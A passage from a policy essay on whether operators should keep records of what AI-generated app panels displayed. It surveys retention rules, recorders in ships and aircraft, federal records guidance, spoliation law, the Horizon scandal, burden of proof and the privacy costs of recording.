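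Rule 17a-4 is stricter about later changes. Brokers once had to store electronic records on media that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they may instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must identify who changed or deleted a record and when, and allow the firm to recreate the original. Neither method shows whether the stored copy matched what the phone displayed.

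In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents' multi-step tasks can be hard to trace and suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions and decisions. It also mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. These suggestions create no new duty, and they concern what the agent received and did rather than how an app displayed the result.

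MiFID II, the EU's main law for investment firms, sets a longer period. Firms must keep their electronic communications about customers' orders for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. The detailed rules also require records from which a regulator can reconstitute each key stage in processing a transaction. The more natural reading is that these are the stages of the order itself, such as receiving, transmitting and executing it, which a firm can reconstitute from order data alone. If telling the customer about the costs is also a key stage, the requirement comes close to a duty to reconstruct the screen. In 2024 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told firms that use AI with retail customers to document their data sources, their algorithms and changes to them over time, all of which a provider could do without keeping any panels.

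The EU's AI Act applies its logging rules only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. An agent that compares pension funds probably falls outside this class. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

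Article 12 mostly leaves the contents of the logs open. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Their logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't require the log to include an image of the screen on which they compared the faces. An investigator could not tell from the minimum log whether the app had cropped one of the photographs.

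California's rule on automated employment decisions covers more data and requires employers to keep it for longer than six months. Since October 2025, employers in the state have had to keep the data that goes into and comes out of such systems for four years, even if a system only helps a person decide. Suppose a manager asks an agent to rank 40 job applicants and sees the first eight without scrolling. The employer must keep the ranking, so the applicant in ninth place can still find out in 2029 where she stood, but it doesn't have to record whether the manager scrolled down to her name. The rule also requires an employer that learns of a complaint to keep the relevant records until the case is over.

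### Ships, control centres and cockpits

Some industries have to record displays. International rules require passenger ships and larger cargo ships to carry a voyage data recorder, which stores the ship's position and speed, the voices on the bridge, and the orders to the rudder and engines. It also stores the radar screen, and recorders installed since July 2014 store the electronic chart too. The standard requires playback to faithfully reproduce the whole display as it appeared at the time. The recorder usually saves an image every 15 seconds.

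The radar's raw signals would not be enough, because the officer on watch can change the picture. She sets the display's range and can filter out echoes from waves and rain, but the filter may also remove a small boat. After a collision, the investigator needs to know whether the boat was on the officer's screen. The pension case also depends on the difference between what the system held and what was in view.

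Even this rule covers only the screens it lists. The American cargo ship El Faro sank in a hurricane in 2015, killing all 33 people on board. Its recorder preserved about 26 hours of data and conversation, but it was not connected to the weather program the captain had relied on, whose storm positions could be many hours old. Investigators had to use the supplier's data files and what the officers said on the bridge to work out what the program had displayed.

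The international minimum for air traffic control is narrower. Control centres must record radar and other surveillance data and keep them for at least 30 days. Some also record the controller's screen, which can differ from a replay of the data. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while technicians were working on the radar system at the Zurich control centre. The system was running in a reduced mode, without the usual visual warning of a possible collision. Someone who replayed the same radar data on a fully working system could have seen a warning that the controller did not get.

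In 2000 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended cameras in airliner cockpits. Pilots' unions objected, and the American authorities have never required the cameras. A later international standard focuses on the instruments. It requires large aeroplanes whose designs were submitted for approval since January 2023 to carry a recorder that captures the information on the flight deck's electronic displays and the crew's use of switches.

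The shipping and aviation industries accepted such recording partly because an accident may kill the witnesses, and others still in service may have the same fault. Recording is also easier there because the displays are few and their makers can build in a connection to the recorder, whereas a pension app runs on thousands of kinds of phone that belong to its customers. The recorder copies the screens of professionals at work, but a customer at home has a stronger claim to privacy, even when the recording might help her.

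How long a record is kept may matter as much. The first voyage recorders had to keep only 12 hours of data. Newer ones keep 48 hours in the capsules designed to survive a sinking, and 30 days in a unit on board. This is enough because a collision between ships is obvious at once, so somebody can secure the recording in time. Nobody knows on December 1, 2026 that the saver's panel will matter, so a pension provider would have to keep millions of ordinary panels for years to have the one in dispute.

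Marine and aviation accident investigators also look for causes and leave blame to the courts, and aviation rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings. These limits made it easier for crews to agree to being recorded. The protection is incomplete, since Italian prosecutors used the cruise ship Costa Concordia's voyage recorder at its captain's trial. A pension provider would have no such protection. It would record its own panels mainly so that customers and regulators could use them against it, although a good panel would also be its best defence.

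### When an AI answer becomes a government record

Whether an American federal agency must keep a record depends partly on what officials do with the information. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and forbids them to destroy records without an approved schedule. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo dated August 21, explains how the Act applies to prompts, outputs and logs. In *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, Will (2026) quotes an official's figure of over 3.4 million AI users across government in May.

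Under the Act, information is a record if an agency made or received it and it is preserved, or appropriate for preservation, because of its value as evidence or data. According to the National Archives, an output that stays on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" received. It is received if somebody downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes.

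The memo then lists circumstances that count towards making something a record, such as officials relying on it to make a decision, officials sharing it, or the agency needing it for legal reasons. In one example, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, changes her topic and never uses the answers. Those are probably not records, even if she has switched on a log of her queries. In another, an agency routinely logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. When its security department copies one employee's log to investigate possible misuse, the copy becomes a record.

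The memo's examples do not settle the hardest case, in which an official relies on an output that nobody saves. Suppose a benefits officer asks an agent about a claim, reads the generated panel, refuses the claim and closes the panel without saving it. Her reliance on the panel weighs in favour of treating it as a record. But the memo lists outputs as likely records only if someone has captured and saved them in an agency system, so an agency could argue that she created no record. A claimant could reply that the Act requires adequate documentation of decisions, a requirement the memo quotes, and that the officer should therefore have saved the panel.

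Even if a panel counts as a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. According to the memo, agencies may destroy a "transitory" record when they no longer need it, provided they need it for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. They may also destroy an "intermediary" record once they have created the later record it was used for. A panel behind a refused claim could well be needed in an appeal, so it should not be transitory. But an agency might call it intermediary and delete it as soon as the refusal letter exists. The letter would contain the officer's reasons, but nobody could then check whether the panel had left out a document that favoured the claimant.

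The memo expressly excludes discovery in lawsuits. An official who deletes something that is not a federal record may therefore still breach a legal hold if the claimant has already threatened to sue.

Critics think the line is in the wrong place. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026), published in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, argues that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) objects that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues more broadly that because prompts help determine the answer, the public is as entitled to know them as to know who helps form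 policy.

The National Archives bases its position on the statute, under which information does not become a record merely because an agency made or received it. The Archives compares unused AI answers to rough notes and uncirculated drafts, which officials have always been free to throw away. It leaves most decisions to the agencies because their needs differ, and applies the same schedule to a report or an email whether or not AI helped write it.

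The comparison with rough notes is persuasive for the employee who abandoned her white paper, because keeping every idle question from millions of users would make the useful records hard to find. It is weaker for the benefits officer, because a generated panel, unlike her own notes, comes before her thinking and may have shaped it with facts that a model selected. Treating the panel as a record only if it is captured also rewards officers for not saving it, since saving it creates a record that a court or journalist can ask for and closing it arguably does not.

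The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* says that AI interactions are public records if the input or output meets the state's definition, and gives prompts as an example. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, North Carolina's retention requirements cover both prompts and outputs, and officials generally may not destroy public records except as a schedule allows.

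A US court order offers a better model for information that is about to vanish. DRG News (2026) reported in May that a court ordered White House staff not to send presidential records by text or disappearing message without copying an official account. If the same rule applied to the benefits officer, she could use a temporary panel to decide a claim as long as the software copied the panel's contents to the case file.

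In October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing that was to include policies on keeping AI-related documents, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

### The Justice Department and zero data retention

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced how federal prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at private companies that develop or use AI. These programmes are the internal controls with which companies try to prevent crime. The department calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a label that President Trump ordered agencies to adopt in September. The label covers ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it would include a pension agent.

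Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and what the people involved did, including any instructions, warnings and decisions. Suggested questions include whether staff independent of the project can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins, that is, carry out a legal hold.

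The DOJ memo on corporate use of AI creates no new legal duty. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo as stating that it doesn't require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". But the memo can still affect which records firms keep. Prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance programme when they decide whether to charge a company, and a company that can't explain what its agent did will find it harder to get credit for its controls. The memo also limits prosecutors. Under most statutes, weak controls do not prove criminal intent, and prosecutors may credit a sensible programme that failed to prevent a crime.

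The memo singles out zero data retention for scrutiny. Under this arrangement, the company that supplies the model doesn't store the customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by supplier. Firms often want this to keep confidential material off other companies' servers. The memo says prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the firm kept other evidence.

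An operator can keep its own records even if its model supplier has zero data retention. The pension provider, for example, could save every panel on its own servers. That would protect savers' data from the supplier and preserve the evidence, and it would be easy to defend. A firm that kept no records anywhere could probably justify this for an agent that tidies up meeting notes, but would have much more trouble justifying it for one that moves people's savings. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat firms that limited their records because of privacy laws.

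It is debatable whether a "reliable account" has to include what the screen showed. When the employee approves a payment to a recipient under sanctions, the agent's log may show that it retrieved the recipient's name and that she approved the payment 20 seconds later. If she had to scroll down to see the name, an account that leaves this out is misleading about her decision. A company could reply that the memo lists instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and that its logs cover all four. Nobody has tested either reading, and the memo guides prosecutors rather than the judge in the saver's civil case.

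### How long products keep their logs

How long a firm keeps its records often depends on the settings of the software it bought. *Auditing LLM interactions*, from the office automation company UiPath, describes a log of what certain features sent to a language model and what came back. Entries stay visible for 60 days, and customers can export any they need for longer. Administrators can also turn off saving of inputs and outputs.

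GitLab, a platform for software developers, by contrast doesn't store its agents' audit events until a customer switches storage on, according to its *Audit AI events*, which describes a feature still in testing. Once storage is on, GitLab keeps only details such as the time, the model and the names of the tools used for some tasks, without any prompts or responses. Neither product is built for consumer panels, but a provider that relied on similar defaults could have a short log or none.

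The table applies each period to a record made on December 1, 2026, as if every rule covered it and were already in force. The saver sues in December 2028.

| Rule or product | Period | Earliest loss | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's audit events | None until the customer turns storage on | December 1, 2026 | Data |
| Ship's voyage data recorder | 30 days on board | December 31, 2026 | The radar and chart screens |
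| Air traffic surveillance data | 30 days | December 31, 2026 | Data, though some centres add screens |
| UiPath's log | 60 days unless exported | January 30, 2027 | Data |
| EU AI Act | Six months | June 1, 2027 | Data |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, communications | Three years | December 1, 2029 | A copy of the message |
| California, employment decisions | Four years | December 1, 2030 | Data |
| MiFID II | Five years | December 1, 2031 | Messages and order data |

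Only the last three retention periods are long enough for her case, and none of those rules clearly requires a record of where the exit charge appeared. The rule that does cover what the screen showed would have allowed the recording to be deleted within a month. A log kept for six months would have been deleted a year and a half before she needed it.

Short retention periods in products can also cause firms to breach longer legal duties. A broker that has to keep messages for three years but relies on a 60-day log must export each entry before it expires. If a customer's lawyer writes 50 days after an entry is logged, the firm has ten days to recognise the threat of a lawsuit, find the product that holds the log, and have the entry copied.

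## Who bears the loss when the record is missing

Suppose the judge in 2028 has no record of where the exit charge appeared, and the saver and the provider give opposite accounts. Who bears the $2,000 loss depends partly on why the record is missing. The table gives the usual American result for three possible reasons, using the same panel each time.

| What happened | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
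| Nobody made a record | The app never stored the scroll position | No penalty. If the remaining evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses |
| The operator deleted the record on an ordinary schedule | The log expired on January 30, 2027, and the saver first complained in December 2028 | The same, though a regulator may fine the provider if a retention law covered the log |
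| The operator lost the record after a duty to preserve it arose | The saver's lawyer wrote in March 2027 and the software deleted the log on June 1 | The judge can repair the harm to the saver's case, and can assume the worst if the provider meant to deprive her of the log |

Only the last of these is spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve.

In the other two, the burden of proof can settle the case. The saver is suing, so she normally has to prove that the provider failed to tell her about the charge. If she and the provider's witness are equally believable, she loses. If the provider were relying on an arbitration clause in the panel, it would have to prove what the panel contained, as Eventbrite had to, and the missing record would count against the provider.

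A firm can also be at a disadvantage in court if it never made a record that the law required. In Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery (1946), workers sued for unpaid time, and their employer had not kept adequate records of their hours, as federal wage law required. The US Supreme Court held that the workers needed only enough evidence for a "just and reasonable inference" about the hours. The employer then had to produce the exact figures or rebut the inference. A stricter rule would have let the employer benefit from its failure to keep records. The pension provider can reply that no statute requires it to record its panels.

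### Rule 37(e), step by step

Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed the loss of electronic evidence in US federal courts. A judge would apply it to the log deleted in June 2027 as follows:

1. **Duty.** The provider must have had a duty to preserve the log because it expected a lawsuit. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule doesn't create this duty but relies on the one judges had already developed. The lawyer's letter in March triggers it.
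2. **Reasonable steps.** The log must be gone because the provider failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The official notes don't demand perfection, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. A provider that switched off the deletion and then lost the log in a flood has probably done enough, but one that ignored the letter has not.
3. **Replacement.** If the saver can get the same information elsewhere, for instance from the company that supplies the model, the rule doesn't apply. A panel that the provider re-generates in 2028 is no replacement, because it is a new panel.
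4. **Prejudice.** If the loss harms the saver's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge could let the jury hear about the deletion, or stop the provider's employee from testifying about how the panels usually looked.
5. **Intent.** The judge may go further only on finding that the provider meant to deprive the saver of the log's use in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the log was unfavourable to the provider, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or simply enter judgment for the saver.

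Allman (2020) quotes the view that the intent requirement was the biggest change the 2015 amendment made. Several federal appeals courts had previously allowed a jury to infer that evidence lost through negligence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. They can no longer do this for electronic records, but *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that the law on physical evidence stayed the same. So in some courts, a firm that carelessly lost a paper notice of the exit charge could face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly deleted the panel.

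Judges can infer intent from the way a company uses its software. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google's chat software deleted many internal messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. Google left that choice to employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation, and in December 2023 he told the jurors they could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. Google lost the case. In the government's case about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have affected his finding that Google had broken the law.

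Rule 37(e) covers stored information that a party should have kept but lost, so it does not help when the provider never recorded the panel or its scroll position. The court in Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell did count data in working memory as stored, but the saver's panel left the phone's memory long before anyone expected a lawsuit. Judges can't easily get round the rule either, because the official note, which the blog e-Discovery Team reproduces, bars them from using their inherent powers or state law to decide when to impose the rule's measures. A separate claim for spoliation survives in states that recognise one, but it too generally requires evidence that once existed.

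The rule therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against recording, because only a provider that keeps logs risks a sanction for failing to act on a lawyer's letter in time.

### Records that a company says it doesn't have

Missing records sometimes turn up later. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

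In the lawsuit that followed, Benavides v. Tesla, the plaintiffs wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it couldn't find the data. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. These showed that within minutes of the crash the car had sent a file to Tesla's servers and deleted its local copy. Tesla then located the file. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and denied that it had hidden anything. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can tell how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict.

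Rule 37(e) rarely matters once someone recovers the data, because it covers only lost data. Other rules penalise a party that fails to hand over what it has. But the plaintiffs in Benavides could expose that failure only because they had access to the car's computer, which held traces of the upload. The pension saver's expert could similarly examine the 2026 version of the app. If its code sent scroll positions to the server, the provider would have to explain why it has no record of them.

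This problem is harder for families when the user has died, because the user can no longer describe the conversation. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company called them confidential trade secrets. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, sued OpenAI in California. The estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide his full conversations with ChatGPT, leaving the estate to rely on the parts he had posted online.

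The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted them in their complaint against OpenAI. The company answered that the excerpts lacked context and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. A family searching a phone for panels generated by an agent might find much less, because the app removes each panel when the agent has finished with it.

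### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will soon give some injured people more help when evidence is missing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026; a correction in May changed the date from December 9.

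The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, as well as financial losses that result from such harm. It wouldn't help the pension saver, because it doesn't cover a $2,000 charge on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money that an AI agent loses, and reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. A manufacturer can't use its terms to exclude liability for harm that the directive does cover.

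In another invented example, set in March 2027, the agent in a newly released diabetes app draws a panel with an insulin dose and a button to confirm it. A warning not to inject twice is below the visible area. The user takes a second dose and ends up in hospital.

1. She sues, and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's records and the doses stored on her insulin pen.
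2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require it in an easily understandable form. The manufacturer might then have to display the panel instead of handing over a component description.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. The user doesn't have to show that the manufacturer intended to hide anything.
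4. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that fixed code always placed the warning above the button. If it can't, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm, provided the harm is typical of such a defect.

If the manufacturer never recorded its panels, it has no such evidence at its disposal. On a natural reading, it has not failed to disclose anything, so step 3 doesn't apply. The user could turn to another provision, which requires the court to presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, in particular because of technical complexity. She would argue that nobody can reconstruct what a model drew. The manufacturer would answer that the difficulty comes from its missing records, not from the product's complexity.

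A court also presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. This is the closest the directive comes to penalising a firm for a record it never made, but it applies only if another law requires the logging. The EU AI Act's logging duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't mention what appears on a user's screen.

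A manufacturer may also argue that a badly placed warning is poor information rather than a product defect. In Krone (C-65/20, 2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the mistaken advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The diabetes patient can reasonably reply that the warning's position is part of the product's presentation and design, which the new directive tells courts to consider.

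The directive takes effect through national laws, and many of them are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and it applies from December 9 (*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's proposed starting date is January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

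National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish draft laws use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants in those countries to get a presumption. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own, so courts may have to decide whether it allows this wording.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which could have included claims for lost money where national law allows them. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that members of the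 European Parliament are now split over bringing such rules back. Even the withdrawn version would probably not have helped the pension saver, because an agent that compares funds is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which favours whoever relies on the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

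Until 2000, the prosecution had to show that a computer was working properly before using its output as evidence. The Law Gazette reports that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this requirement, as the Post Office had wanted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon had reported shortfalls that did not exist. According to Mayer Brown (2025), an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

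A fault in Horizon shows how a log can mislead when nobody knows what was on the screen. In 2015 a worker from the Dalmellington branch in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so she pressed the button again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Each log entry matched a real button press, and nobody could understand why she kept pressing without knowing that the screen had stayed open.

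A similar presumption would help the pension provider. Its log contains the exit charge and no error report, so the court would start by assuming that the software had displayed the charge. To rebut this, the saver would need evidence of a fault, but the provider holds the bug reports. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone can contest computer evidence "without having proper access to the system" that produced it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

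The Ministry of Justice doubts that the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. In a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, it blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which it says a change to the presumption could not prevent. The Court of Appeal's findings support part of this. When it quashed 39 convictions in Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the court found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. But the court also found that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing.

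Better disclosure would have worked for Horizon because records of its faults existed. It can't help a saver whose phone failed to display the exit charge if the software never stored such failures. Even if the provider handed over every file it has, she would have nothing to rebut the presumption with. Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon, came close to this situation. Lord Beamish told the same debate that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked with help from people who came forward.

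Reform has been slow. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption, so that a court would admit disputed computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that its courts continue to function. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to act through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) made no change on computer evidence.

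PROBabLE Futures (2025) would place the burden on the prosecution and vary the scrutiny across three types of system: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This distinction suits generated interfaces, because last month's test of a breathalyser is good evidence of how it works today, while a test of one panel generated by an agent is much weaker evidence about the next. Under such a scheme, an operator could expect closer scrutiny of a claim about what its model drew than of a claim about what its fixed code always displays.

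### Whether the operator should have to prove what it showed

An obvious remedy is to make the operator prove what was on the screen. The argument is that the operator chose an interface whose contents disappear and could have kept a record cheaply, while the user could not realistically have kept one. It also assumes that a loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it.

EU consumer law already applies this idea to many online sales. Under Article 6(9) of the Consumer Rights Directive, the trader has to prove that it gave the customer the required information. In CA Consumer Finance (C-449/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that a lender bears the same burden and can't meet it merely with a standard clause in which the borrower confirms receiving the information. A button marked "I have read the charges" on a pension panel would be weak evidence for the same reason.

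The burden of proof also affects whether firms keep records. Suppose 100 savers each claim $2,000, saying they never saw the exit charge. The panel had displayed it clearly in 90 cases but not in the other ten, and the only possible evidence is the provider's records, if it kept any.

| Who has the burden | Provider pays if it kept good records | Provider pays if it kept none |
|---|---|---|
| The savers | $20,000 | Nothing |
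| The provider | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Good records cost the provider $20,000 if the savers have the burden of proof, but save it $180,000 if the provider has the burden. Without records, however, the result is wrong in ten cases if the savers have the burden and in 90 if the provider does. Shifting the burden to the provider therefore makes sense mainly because it gets firms to keep records, and it would be unfair to apply the rule to panels that a firm displayed before it could have known about it.

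The argument assumes that the operator chose the interface. The pension provider did, and could have put its charges on a fixed page. The assumption is less true of a financial adviser with 300 clients who rents an agent from one company and reaches clients through another company's assistant. He designed neither the agent nor the assistant, and may have no access to the logs. The Product Liability Directive offers a partial model. An injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the loss among themselves. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may also agree in advance not to pass the loss on to that firm.

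The premise that records are cheap is also less true for small operators. Storage costs little, but somebody has to build the recording software. If that costs $50,000, the cost is 25 cents for each of the provider's 200,000 savers and $167 for each of the adviser's 300 clients. It would make more sense to expect the agent's supplier to build the software once for all its customers.

The user's inability to keep a record is a matter of degree. She could have taken a screenshot, but she had no reason to expect a dispute. If the provider had emailed her a signed copy when she clicked, she could prove what was on the screen as easily as the provider could, and there would be little reason to shift the burden of proof.

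A heavier burden could also lead firms to record too much. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions already drives companies to preserve far more electronic material than they need, at a high cost. A provider that could lose any case in which it has no picture of the screen might record every session. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by shifting the burden only for screens on which a user commits to something, such as a payment or a transfer, and by accepting proof other than pictures. The provider could then use as proof fixed code that always places the charge above the button, and would have no reason to record a saver who is only browsing.

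Invented claims are a more serious problem. If the provider had no record and bore the full burden, any saver who regretted a transfer could say that she never saw the charge. But a court could shift only the burden of production, which requires a party to offer some evidence, and leave the saver with the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Once she had made a plausible case, the provider would have to produce credible evidence of what it displayed. She would win if it produced none, but otherwise she would still have to persuade the judge.

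A dishonest saver could still win against a provider that had kept no records. She would have to lie under oath, though, and the provider could look for other evidence, such as a message to a friend mentioning the charge. Her own duty to preserve evidence begins once she plans to sue, so she could face sanctions under Rule 37(e) if she wiped her phone after hiring a lawyer.

Deciding what should count as a plausible case is harder. It would be safer for a court to ask for facts that someone can check, such as the $2,000 deduction on the saver's statement and the click at 10:14, than for a detailed account of the panel. A court might want that account to discourage false claims, but an honest saver is unlikely to remember the layout of a panel she used once, two years earlier, and a liar can invent as much detail as she likes.

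## Keeping less: privacy, fixed disclosures and sampling

If an operator can lose a lawsuit because a record is missing, a cautious one will want to record every screen. Privacy lawyers and security engineers usually advise keeping as little as possible, because stored records can be stolen or subpoenaed. If the pension provider recorded every screen, after two years it would hold two million pictures of its savers' finances, and it might need a few dozen of them.

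### What a recorded screen gives away

A screenshot contains everything on the screen, including details of people who never dealt with the operator. The pension panel might name the saver's husband as the person who inherits her fund. When a manager asks an agent to rank 40 job applicants, a recording of the result contains details of all the applicants, who don't know the recording exists.

Microsoft faced this objection over Recall, a Windows feature it announced in May 2024. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the text in it searchable, so the user can find something she saw weeks earlier. The pictures stay on her computer. But the first version kept the extracted text in an unencrypted database, and security researchers showed that malicious software could copy it. Microsoft postponed the launch, made the feature optional, encrypted the pictures and released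 Recall in April 2025.

These changes protect the computer's owner better than the people who write to her. If a friend sends her a message that disappears after an hour, Recall may still have a screenshot of it. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal therefore began marking the window of its Windows app as copyright-protected, which keeps it out of screenshots.

Sensitive records can be stolen even when an operator has good reasons to store them. A hacker copied the notes of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and in 2020 blackmailed the company and then the patients. A stolen pension panel would do less harm, but a fraudster could learn from it how much money a saver has and which fund she is thinking of leaving.

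People may also ask different questions when they know that someone keeps the answers. After Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about 20%, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. State surveillance is more frightening than a pension provider's archive, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for agents. The nearest evidence is a Reuters report, quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026), that some American lawyers tell clients not to treat chatbots as trusted confidants when their freedom or liability is at stake. A saver who wants to know what would happen to her pension if she left her husband might not ask an agent that keeps her question for six years.

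### Chat logs in court

Users who deleted a ChatGPT conversation could expect OpenAI to erase it within 30 days, until a court order in the company's copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers prevented it. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Wang refused at first, and asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. In May, Wang (2025) found in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order, and she ordered the company to preserve the logs even where a privacy law called for deletion.

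The judge wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The concern is reasonable, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might well delete the conversation. But the order also covered users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that conflicts with the company's promises to users. When OpenAI updated the page in October, after the order had ended, it was still storing some conversations from April to September 2025. It had agreed to keep those from outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

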